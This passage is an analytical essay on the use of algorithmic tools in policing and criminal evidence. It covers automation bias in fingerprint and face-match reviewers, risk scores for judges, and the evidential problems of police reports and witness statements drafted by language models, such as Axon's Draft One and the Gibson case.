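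Even if recording a judgement first does not reduce bias, it lets a court see what the analyst thought before the software could influence her. This seems enough to justify a step that usually takes a few minutes.

### An invented case: the student's bank account

In an invented case in England, a bank's monitoring tool flags a student's account as a likely mule account, one that criminals use to move stolen money. Over nine days, eleven people paid in a total of £18,400, and most of the money left within an hour each time. The bank reports the account, and the report reaches a police financial investigator.

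A colleague removes the tool's score and gives the analyst the student's transactions, along with those of two accounts the tool did not flag. She writes down what she notices about all three. The student's payments do look like a money mule's, but she can think of innocent reasons for them, and each would leave different traces in the records.

| Innocent explanation | What she would expect to find | What she finds |
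|---|---|---|
| He was collecting money for a group holiday | Payments to a travel company, from people who know him | The money went to four newly opened accounts, and the eight payers who replied have never heard of him |
| He was selling things online | Adverts, postage costs and buyers who received goods | No adverts or postage, and none of the eight payers who replied was buying anything |
| Someone else had taken over his account | Logins from an unfamiliar device or place | Every login came from a phone he had used for two years |

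She gets the evidence for this table by asking a Crown Court judge to order the bank to produce its records, and by contacting the people who paid. In her application she describes the transactions and tells the judge that software first flagged them. Eight of the eleven payers make statements saying that a caller pretending to be from their bank persuaded them to transfer the money.

None of this proves that the student knew or suspected that the money came from crime, which money laundering requires. Someone in his home could have borrowed his phone, or a friend could have lied to him about the money. The police then lawfully examine his phone and find messages in which a man offers him £200 for each transfer. The student asks in reply whether the police can trace the payments.

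The investigator's statement sets out the payments, the accounts that received them, the explanations she tested and the records she used. She also notes that three of the payers did not respond. She mentions the tool only to say, "An automated alert from the bank drew my attention to this account. I have not relied on the alert as evidence." She can defend every other sentence by pointing to a record or explaining a comparison she made herself.

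### Removing the flag

To check whether the investigator reached her own conclusion, a prosecutor can take the flag out of the file and ask whether the remaining evidence still proves the case. Here it does. The flag told her whose records to request, but it didn't affect what the bank had recorded, what the payers said or what the student wrote.

Now suppose there were no messages and no payer had come forward. The investigator writes that the payments "are consistent with mule activity" and that the system gave the account a score of 91 out of 100. Without the score, the only evidence is some unusual payments. The prosecution would be using the score as evidence of guilt, so it should have to prove that the score is reliable by calling a witness who can explain it and presenting tests on similar accounts.

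The answer is less obvious when an expert gives an opinion after seeing the output. Swofford and Champod address this with six levels of reliance on an algorithm, from none at Level 0 to complete at Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the examiner forms her opinion before using the algorithm as a check, which is optional at Level 1 and compulsory at Level 2. She can therefore probably still give her opinion if a court excludes the algorithm's result. At Level 4, the algorithm supplies the conclusion and a person only checks that the laboratory used it properly, so excluding the result probably leaves nothing to present. At Level 5, where no person takes part, it almost certainly leaves nothing.

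At Level 3 the examiner sees the output before forming her opinion. Swofford and Champod think the evidence would probably still stand here too if the algorithm were excluded, because the output was only one factor among many. That seems optimistic, because an examiner who saw a high score before comparing two prints cannot know whether she would have reached the same conclusion without it, even if she sincerely believes she would have. If she had recorded her opinion first, the court could check the record. This is a good reason to prefer Level 2 when a case depends on the examiner's judgement, although Swofford and Champod consider both levels suitable targets for fingerprint work.

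### The problem of lookalikes

Some evidence seems to remain when the flag is removed, even though the search has made it much weaker. The most important example is a witness's identification of the person a face search found.

If the thief is not in the database, a larger database is more likely to contain someone who looks a lot like him. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a witness, a database of 10,000 people probably contains no such person, but a database of 10 million contains about 100. If the police show the best match to the shop assistant, she may well identify him as the thief, because the software chose him for his resemblance to the thief.

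Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a witness recognises the real thief 80 per cent of the time. She wrongly picks an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time if the police found him through, say, a stolen phone, but 40 per cent of the time if a face search chose him for his likeness to the thief. Her identification has a likelihood ratio of 16 in the stolen-phone case (0.80 divided by 0.05) but only 2 after the face search (0.80 divided by 0.40). If the suspect was equally likely to be the thief or not before she saw him, her identification raises the probability that he is the thief from 50 per cent to about 94 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. A jury that did not know about the search would probably give her identification the same weight in both cases.

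In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches that he did not commit. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to a video of the thief, and a security contractor had then picked him out of a set of photographs. She had seen the theft only on video, so her choice added almost no evidence to the software's match.

Expert examiners face the same problem. The FBI found Mayfield by searching the prints of tens of millions of people, and his was unusually similar to the one from Madrid. Gibb and Riemen warn that examiners will meet more of these close non-matches as fingerprint databases grow. The problem can also arise without physical resemblance. The bank's tool chose the student's account because its payments looked suspicious, so a second analyst who agrees that they look suspicious adds little evidence. The messages on his phone are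 much stronger evidence, because an innocent student with odd-looking payments would be very unlikely to have written them.

The police can reduce the problem by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance, such as the stolen goods or the location of the suspect's phone. If they need a witness, they could fill the line-up with other people whom the software ranked highly but who could not have committed the crime. The witness would then have to distinguish the suspect from people who resemble the thief about as closely as he does. This suggestion is untested, and the police may not always find suitable people.

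### Leads that disappear from the file

Calling an output a lead can also hide it from the defence. An officer who thinks a lead is not evidence may leave it out of the file. The defendant's lawyer then sees a confident identification by a shop assistant, with no sign that software chose the photograph, and has no reason to ask about the other faces on the list.

This is sometimes deliberate. In 2013 Reuters reported that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had taught agents to recreate the trail of evidence to conceal how some investigations began, a practice known as parallel construction. But carelessness can have the same effect. At Swofford and Champod's Level 1, an examiner may run an algorithm after forming her opinion, and the result is not part of her reported conclusion. If she declares a match and the algorithm gives a low score, her report could leave out a disagreement that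 the defence would want to know about.

The police should therefore record every search that led them to a suspect, even if they don't plan to rely on it, and tell the prosecutor about it. The rules on disclosure determine what they must then give the defence, including any logs. In the student's case, his lawyer can learn from the sentence about the bank's alert that a tool was involved and that there may be a record to ask for.

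## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Keeping an analyst independent of a tool is useful only if she can tell a wrong output from a right one. Psychologists who have tested this ability often find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. They also find people overruling tools that were right, and in some experiments this mistake is more common.

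### Fingerprint examiners

The secretly shuffled fingerprint lists described earlier came from Dror and Wertheim (2011), *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. The experiment was unusually realistic because the researchers added 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality to the ordinary work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were being studied. Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a search program. The researchers placed the true match at or near the top of some lists and at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of the rest. The examiners had to compare every candidate, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

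When the true match was on the list, the examiners failed to identify it 27.4 per cent of the time. Its position on the list made no overall difference. They missed it in 26.2 per cent of comparisons when it was at the top and 26.3 per cent when it was at the bottom. But when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down the list.

They also made 49 false identifications. In 37 of these, the examiner had marked two or more prints on the same list as matches, which suggests a slip such as clicking the wrong button. Most of the other 12 were of the first or second candidate. Examiners may have deferred to the program, or they may have erred there because the program ranks prints by likeness, which puts the non-matching prints that are easiest to mistake for the real one near the top. Lists that contained the true match are a better test of deference. On the 20-candidate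 lists of this kind, examiners made four false identifications, and each time the true match was further down. This is some evidence that the ranking misled them, but four errors are very few, and some may also have been slips.

The search covered only about 3,000 sets of prints and probably found fewer close lookalikes than a search of a national database would, so 12 errors in 55,200 comparisons is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in real casework. Dror and Wertheim thought it was too early to recommend a best practice from their results alone.

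### Matching faces

Passport offices use face recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well Australian passport staff check the results. The staff saw an applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that the software had picked from over a million passport photographs. In half of the trials, the eight faces included an older photograph of the applicant. The staff had 18 seconds to find it or say that it was absent.

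The 24 staff who checked such lists as part of their daily work were right 48.1 per cent of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6 per cent of the time. Someone who rejected every list without looking would have been right 50 per cent of the time but caught no fraud. Staff with many years in the job did no better than newcomers. Seven specialist examiners, some of whom do forensic work for the courts, scored 69.1 per cent. They were much less likely than the others to pick the wrong face, but they overlooked the right one just as often.

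Face-recognition software has improved greatly since 2015, but White and colleagues point out that the lookalikes it finds in an enormous database make the reviewer's job harder.

In that test, the software chose the faces but did not indicate which one was right. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of also giving people an answer. They showed 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no label, while the rest saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair. The labels were right half the time. When the two faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called them a match 19 per cent of the time without a label, 25 per cent with a "same person" label and 17 per cent with a "different people" label.

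The volunteers could still distinguish the faces about as well as before. The label mainly changed how similar two faces had to look before they called them a match. The label had the same effect whether they believed it came from a computer or another person, even though more of them distrusted people than computers. This is another reason to hide the first examiner's conclusion from the second.

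Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, gave people a tool that was right 97.6 per cent of the time and told them its accuracy. In their first experiment, 53 volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with the tool's answer on the screen. Their accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.5 per cent, while a group without the tool stayed at about 75 per cent. But the volunteers using the tool still averaged about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, and would have made only two if they had copied its every answer.

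They did not make up for this by catching the tool's errors. On the few pairs it got wrong, they did worse with its answer than people had done without it. In a later experiment, the researchers made the tool fail only on easy pairs, which people working alone had judged correctly more than 89 per cent of the time. Participants still often failed to correct the mistake.

Overall accuracy doesn't settle whether reviewers should just accept the software's answer, because it counts wrong rejections and wrong acceptances equally. An officer who wrongly rejects a match loses a lead, but one who wrongly accepts a match may pursue an innocent person, and a reviewer who always accepts the software's answer can't catch a false match. The volunteers leaned towards answering "different", so many of their 14 mistakes were probably wrong rejections.

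### Judges and risk scores

Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence if released before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online volunteers to make such predictions from descriptions of real defendants. Volunteers who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score did, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to make higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants, which suggests that people who are free to depart from a score can add their own bias.

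A real judge did not fit this pattern. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge received a risk score in each case. When a defendant stays in jail because he cannot pay cash bail, nobody learns whether he would have behaved well outside, so the study first had to deal with this gap in the records.

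Random assignment lets the researchers tell whether the score reduces unnecessary bail without knowing which of the jailed defendants would have behaved well. Cases with and without a score should include about the same proportion of defendants who would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 30 more of these defendants without bail per thousand cases when she has the score, she must be imposing bail on about 30 fewer of them.

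The score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made them worse. This was one trial in one county, but it is a good reason not to assume, from experiments with very accurate face-matching software, that people are always less accurate than the machine.

Later work has not found large effects either. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and that little is known about how judges respond to them. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial, in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information the judges had. That should make it easier to tell when a judge has a good reason to depart from a score.

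### People with AI, compared with either alone

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 studies from many fields. It compared people using AI with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, people using AI did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The face-matching volunteers fit the second pattern. The Wisconsin judge is an exception to the first, because the judge was more accurate than the score but gained nothing from it.

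Most of those studies predate the spread of generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative systems, including language models, which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

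A vendor could therefore truthfully claim that its tool improves users' work, even if the tool would have done better alone. A police force should ask how users with the tool compare with both users alone and the tool alone.

Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the advice to have software search and a person interpret what it finds, but the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The whole update also calls for caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, in what they describe as a sanity check.

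The 420 papers cover many kinds of task and measure different outcomes, including speed, accuracy and creative quality, so their average is weak evidence of how often a police officer would notice an invented sentence in a draft statement.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such findings undermine the popular policy of having people oversee government algorithms. He examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they call for. He also thought the policies could do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person if the decision is wrong.

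Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the tool.

Part of this criticism applies to the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. In three experiments reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people matched faces less accurately when the label on the screen was wrong. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), these participants followed the labels even when the researchers had told them not to.

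Psychologists who study reviewers tend to be more hopeful than Green. White and colleagues propose testing staff and giving the work to those who do it well, and expect this to bring substantial gains at little cost. On this view, the passport results arose because an organisation gave a difficult task to people it had never tested.

The two positions are close, since tests of reviewers are the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, but they differ over what should happen before that evidence exists. Green's answer seems right when a prosecutor offers an output as proof, because the prosecution has to prove its case and should not be able to rely on an untested review. It is less convincing when the police use the output only as a lead. If they later find strong independent evidence, a poor review of the original match will usually have wasted some of their time, although it may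 also have exposed an innocent person to an investigation.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best result comes from combining judgements that a person and a program made separately. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that combining the responses of one examiner and the leading algorithm gave perfect accuracy on a face-matching test, although neither was perfect alone. The test had only 20 pairs of faces, so this does not mean the combination would be perfect in casework. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers, by contrast, saw the software's answer first, so their judgements were no longer an independent check.

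Because the combined answer is an average, an examiner who thought two faces were different might have to report a match in court. She can defend her own comparison, but she would need test results to defend the average. The laboratory may do better to report both judgements and whether they agree.

Choosing better reviewers also looks promising. The specialist examiners in the passport study scored 21 percentage points higher than their colleagues, but there were only seven specialists, and the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from training, practice, feedback or natural ability. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), volunteers who did well with a face-matching tool also tended to be accurate without it. In their first experiment, Carragher and Hancock found no sign that skilled people gained more from the tool than others. A force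 that selects skilled reviewers can therefore expect better final decisions, mostly because those reviewers were already more accurate.

There is less evidence that training helps. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which training in face comparison had small and inconsistent benefits. They also cite a US government report that found only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Ordinary experience may not help much either, because reviewers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. White and colleagues mention studies in which people became more accurate when they received such feedback or made decisions in groups.

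Showing the software's similarity score along with its answer made only a modest difference. In Carragher and Hancock's second experiment, people's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.6 per cent. This gain was about two points larger than in the first experiment, but people were still 11 points less accurate than the tool.

The evidence is stronger for keeping irrelevant information away from reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka gave 148 members of the public a picture of a robber and three candidate faces, all presumably innocent. They randomly assigned each face a note saying that the man had committed similar crimes, had been in prison at the time of the robbery, or had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, and 26 and 23 per cent chose the other two. A face-search system that displays a candidate's criminal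 record beside his photograph risks the same mistake, and the police could remove the record from the screen. The experiment shows that the notes did harm, but it did not test how accurate people would be without them.

Time may matter as well. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on the machine when they were rushed, and the fingerprint examiners also made more mistakes in quick comparisons. The fingerprint result is only a correlation, so making examiners spend longer might not improve their work.

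### How far the laboratory resembles casework

Most of these experiments used volunteers who had nothing at stake and could not ask a colleague. A forensic examiner might do better, because she may spend weeks on a comparison and a wrong answer could damage her career. But she may also know what the detective hopes to hear, and her images are often much worse than passport photographs.

The experiments also contain far more of what reviewers are looking for than real casework does. Half of White and colleagues' lists included the applicant, but by one estimate only about 1 passport application in 400 is fraudulent. People tend to overlook things they rarely see. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes three experiments in which only 10 per cent of the face pairs showed two different people. The software was right every time, and no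 participant matched its accuracy. When it gave only a yes-or-no answer, people became more inclined to call a pair a match.

Researchers have begun to study the systems that police use. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) examined whether the layout of the Italian police's face-search system and the similarity percentages it can display affect how accurately people identify a face. The team included staff from the Italian forensic police.

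### Measuring the tool and the reviewer together

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 flags, of which 100 are false. A careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the false flags and lets 20 through. A reviewer who defers to the tool catches 40 per cent and lets 60 through. The careful reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct flags, and the deferential one wrongly rejects 1 per cent.

| Flags that pass review | Careful reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
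|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 891 |
| False | 20 | 60 |
| Share that are false | 2.3% | 6.3% |

Both reviewers improve on the tool, whose flags are false 10 per cent of the time. But a manager who looked only at how many correct flags each reviewer let through would prefer the deferential reviewer.

Reviewers may catch far fewer of a facial recognition tool's mistakes than they catch in a laboratory, because a face that fools the software will often fool a person too. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of false matches between randomly chosen strangers might catch only 40 per cent of the lookalikes that a search finds. Multiplying the error rate reported by the tool's maker by a laboratory catch rate therefore gives the right answer only if reviewers catch both sets of mistakes equally often.

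The careful reviewer's catch rate can also change when the tool does. Suppose the maker improves the tool so that only 20 flags in 1,000 are false. At her old catch rate, she would let four through. But she now rarely sees a false flag, and if she starts to expect every flag to be correct, her catch rate might fall to 40 per cent. She would then let 12 through, which is still better than 20 but three times the number the force would have predicted.

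A police force therefore needs to test its own reviewers with its own tool. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the candidate lists that staff check at work, to measure how often staff miss a real match. The force could also run searches for people who are not in the database and add the results to the usual queue, to measure how often reviewers accept a wrong match. Any face they accept from these searches must be a mistake, and a supervisor can remove it before it reaches an investigator.

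The force would need many of these cases. If reviewers wrongly accept 2 out of 10, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 51 per cent. If they accept 20 out of 100, the range narrows to between 13 and 29 per cent. A small force may never run enough searches to get a useful figure, but it could pool its results with other forces that use the same tool and review procedure.

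## Can a language model draft a statement or report that a person signs?

A person who signs a model's draft adopts its words as their own account, whereas an analyst who receives a flag can open the email or photograph behind it and form her own view. In England and Wales, a witness declares on signing that the statement is true to the best of her knowledge and belief, and prosecutors can charge her if she knew it was false. In the United States, prosecutors use an officer's report to decide on charges, and the officer often rereads it before testifying months later.

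The signer can check the draft against her memory, and against a recording if there is one. But reading the draft may alter her memory. In a 1978 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car at a road sign, then asked a question that mentioned either the right sign or a different one. Later, 75 per cent of those asked about the right sign picked the slide they had seen, compared with 41 per cent of those asked about the wrong one. An officer who checks a draft an hour after an arrest may do better, but could still come to remember a plausible detail that the model invented. A missing detail is even easier to overlook, because nothing in the draft points to it.

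### How Draft One works

Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024) estimates that the average American patrol officer spends 30 to 40 per cent of a shift writing reports. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One to shorten this work.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how Axon's system drafts a report. Software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and the officer enters the type of crime, how serious it was and whether anyone is under arrest. The system then sends the transcript and its own instructions to an OpenAI language model, which returns a narrative covering the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the grounds for suspicion or probable cause. The grounds need particular care because only the officer knows why he stopped somebody, and he may never have said so aloud.

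The tool works from sound, so the draft will also omit a knife on a table if nobody mentions it. Officers in one American police department therefore learned to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, and to record a spoken summary. This makes the drafts fuller, but if an officer says "he's reaching for something," that goes into the report whether or not the man was reaching for anything.

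Axon says that, to make officers read the draft, the tool can leave blanks for them to fill in, insert deliberate errors for them to remove, and require them to write a minimum share of the text. The officer must then approve the report, acknowledge that AI helped write it, and confirm that it is accurate. Deliberate errors are a sensible test of whether the officer has read the draft at all, but a poorer test of whether the officer would notice two real events in the wrong order.

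The Associated Press (2024) followed an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who had spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with his dog. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report. The AI draft included another officer's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilmore did not remember hearing. The COPS Office, which supports community policing within the US Justice Department, reports that users see the inclusion of such details as an advantage.

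A model's draft that includes a remark the officer missed helps the investigation but is awkward in court. Under Rule 803(5) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may have a witness's old record read to the jury if the witness once knew the facts and made or adopted the record while they were fresh in his memory. An officer who never noticed the remark cannot truthfully say he once knew of it, so the prosecution would do better to play the recording.

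In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One kept no record of which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. The first draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether an officer corrected the AI's mistakes or approved the text without reading it.

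### Time saved

Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon advertises its Draft One software with a claim by police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut their report-writing time by 82 per cent. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, the department's reports took an average of 8 minutes with the software and 23 without, a cut of 65 per cent. But officers may have used the tool mainly for simple incidents, and Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, suspected that the 82 per cent figure came from officers' own estimates.

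Adams and colleagues tested whether Draft One saves officers time in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. The tool made no significant difference to the time taken. An analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year found no saving either. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes on reports that took about 55 minutes on average, so they could easily have missed a saving of two or three minutes.

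Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant who helped to run the trial, told Proof News that officers probably lost the time checking and correcting the drafts and entering data the AI could not handle. They still felt more efficient, which he attributed to having "a lot less thinking to do". This is worrying because that thinking includes working out what happened and in what order.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. EFF reports that reviewing drafts had cut into the time officers saved by generating them. A 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to the ACLU. In response to the Manchester findings, Axon said Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, but Axon based the total on what police departments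 told it.

The Manchester trial used a language model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Better models should leave officers with fewer mistakes to correct, but they will not shorten the checking itself unless officers check less carefully.

### Quality

Axon ran its own study of report quality. Twenty-four outside experts each read ten narratives without knowing which ones came from Draft One. Two experts read each narrative, so the study covered about 120. Axon concluded that the drafts were as good as officers' own reports or better.

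In a later, similar test that the ACLU describes, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One, to 92 senior officers. The officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving such documents, did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They rated the two kinds about equally overall but rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

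This is a warning, but the evidence is fairly weak. The officers judged how accurate the reports seemed rather than comparing them with recordings. They also rated five qualities. If AI had no effect on any of them and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a one in six chance of a difference this convincing on at least one. A better test would have people compare both kinds of report with the video and count the errors.

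The evaluation of ADA, the Hertfordshire police tool that drafted witness statements from interviews, has a similar gap. Calder and colleagues explain that the evaluators interviewed users and others affected by the tool, and compared statements written by people with statements written by ADA. But the two sets of statements came from different interviews, so the comparison cannot show whether people or ADA make more mistakes with the same witness.

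### What an invented detail does to a case

One ADA statement contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair". Nobody had described the woman during the interview.

Suppose a witness saw a woman leave a burgled house and said nothing about her appearance, but the tool drafting the witness's statement added that the woman had brown hair. If the suspect has brown hair, a prosecutor might think the witness had described her and charge her on evidence that would otherwise be too weak. Her lawyer might read the same statement and advise her to plead guilty.

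The same sentence could also ruin a good case. If the real burglar is blonde, the defence will point out that the witness described somebody else. Even if the witness notices the mistake before signing, the police should list the earlier draft among the unused material. The defence could then argue that she had changed her story, even though the description came only from the software.

Calder and colleagues list 15 police tasks that language models could take on, 17 risks, and 42 examples of how those risks could affect a case. They drew the examples from studying the legal process and earlier research, so the examples show what could go wrong but not how often.

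In one example, a model's safety filters remove swear words from a victim's account. Prosecutors may need the exact words to prove a threat, so without them the suspect might face a lesser charge or none. In another, two officers describe the same arrest and the software turns their notes into nearly identical statements. A defence lawyer can then suggest that the officers agreed on a story, even if each wrote their notes honestly and independently.

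Errors can also pass from one document to the next. Police may use witness statements to write the case summary, and a prosecutor may rely on that summary at sentencing if the defendant pleads guilty. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73 per cent of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. Those cases have no trial at which a witness could point out that a statement includes something they never said.

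West Midlands Police used Copilot while preparing material about a proposed ban on supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club. The material mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. When the chief constable later answered for the document before a parliamentary committee, he did not know where the match had come from and said he had understood it came from a Google search.

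### R v Gibson

Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of criminal damage, and received 44 months in prison. He sought permission to appeal against the sentence, partly because the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement that a police officer had produced with Copilot.

Dolan and Hill quote the officer's instructions to Copilot from the judgment. The officer uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", one that focused on the knife offence and met "the higher harm category for sentencing", which can lead to a longer sentence. The officer then quoted the sentencing guideline and said the goal was the highest sentence and a statement that would "make a judge or reader weep".

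The officer chose the legal conclusion first and then asked for a text to fit it. The text drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy.

The sentencing judge had apparently thought so too. He relied on only two facts from the statement, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that she had said both in her interview. It concluded that the AI-written statement had not increased the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed. The court nevertheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement "in this way" and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case.

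The words "in this way" leave some doubt about how far the ruling goes. Dolan and Hill think the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means. They point out that it has long been proper for police officers to write statements for witnesses, as long as each statement is the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness reads and adopts it. An officer who asked a model to put an interview into chronological order, then had the witness correct it, would have a much better defence than the officer in *Gibson*. But in the passage Dolan and Hill quote, the court does not approve of this either.

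The result also depended on a judge recognising the style. A more careful officer could ask for a plain statement that covers every element of the offence, and get one just as slanted but much harder to spot. The defence would then need the transcript and the instructions to show how the statement was produced.

The instructions given to a chatbot are also at issue in Derbyshire, where a detective is under criminal investigation over allegations of using AI to create evidence. OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) describes this as the first known British case of its kind. According to Thorne, the detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, and the authorities are reviewing several rape convictions as a result. Nobody has been charged.

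Witnesses can also compromise their own accounts. In *R v FGD* (2026), the only prosecution witness in a rape trial had used AI to write questions about their account and suggest answers. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. Mondaq's *A Witness's Own Use Of AI To Prepare For Cross-examination* explains that the Court of Appeal reversed the decision because there were less drastic ways to deal with the unfairness. The court still warned that evidence from a witness who prepares this way might have to be excluded.

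### Rules on AI-written reports

Two American states have passed laws that allow AI-written police reports under certain conditions. Utah's SB 180 took effect in 2025 and California's SB 524 in January 2026. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI. The office had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. It also feared that officers would certify reports containing mistakes they had missed, and then lose their credibility in court.

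| | Disclose the use of AI? | Officer vouches for the report? | Keep the first AI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, and name the program | Yes, by signing that the facts are true | Yes, for as long as the report |
| Utah | Yes | Yes, by certifying a review for accuracy | Not required by SB 180 |
| King County prosecutor (2024) | Does not accept AI-written narratives | Does not apply | Does not apply |

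California's law also requires a record of who used the AI and which video and audio it drew on. A defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report to see which words the officer added, corrected or left alone. Utah's disclaimer is much less useful, because it tells the lawyer only that software helped to write the report, not whether the software changed anything important.

England and Wales had no legislation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings as of September 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. But the general code on disclosure already requires the police to keep a draft witness statement if its content differs from the final version. In Hertfordshire, officers had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement that they produced with ADA, which added work for the police and prosecutors. Dolan and Hill suggest that signers should also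 have to confirm that the words are their own, or say that they used AI.

### Should the officer write first?

The case for allowing AI drafts, with disclosure and retention, is that reports officers write themselves have flaws too. Tired officers forget things, some officers write badly, and a transcript may preserve words that help the defendant. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* proposes that the Justice Department fund independent evaluations, and that each state and local agency use the results to decide whether and how to adopt the technology. A ban would make it harder to learn which uses are worthwhile.

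But a saved draft shows only what the software wrote, not what the officer remembered before reading it. If he leaves a false sentence in place, it will appear in both the draft and the final report, so a lawyer won't find the mistake by comparing them. She would need a recording that covers the event or an account the officer gave before reading the draft.

The ACLU argues that there is no way, even in theory, to keep an AI draft from contaminating an officer's memory, and that officers should describe what happened themselves. That seems too strong if the officer records his account before he sees a draft, much as a fingerprint examiner can mark the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. The recording preserves what the officer remembered before reading the draft, even if his memory changes later.

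Drafting by AI did not save a measurable amount of time in Manchester, which weakens the usual objection that writing first takes time. Instead of writing a full report first, the officer could record a two-minute summary of what he saw, what he did and why, as some officers in Manchester learned to do to improve their drafts. Researchers have not yet shown that this reduces errors, and a hurried summary would have its own omissions.

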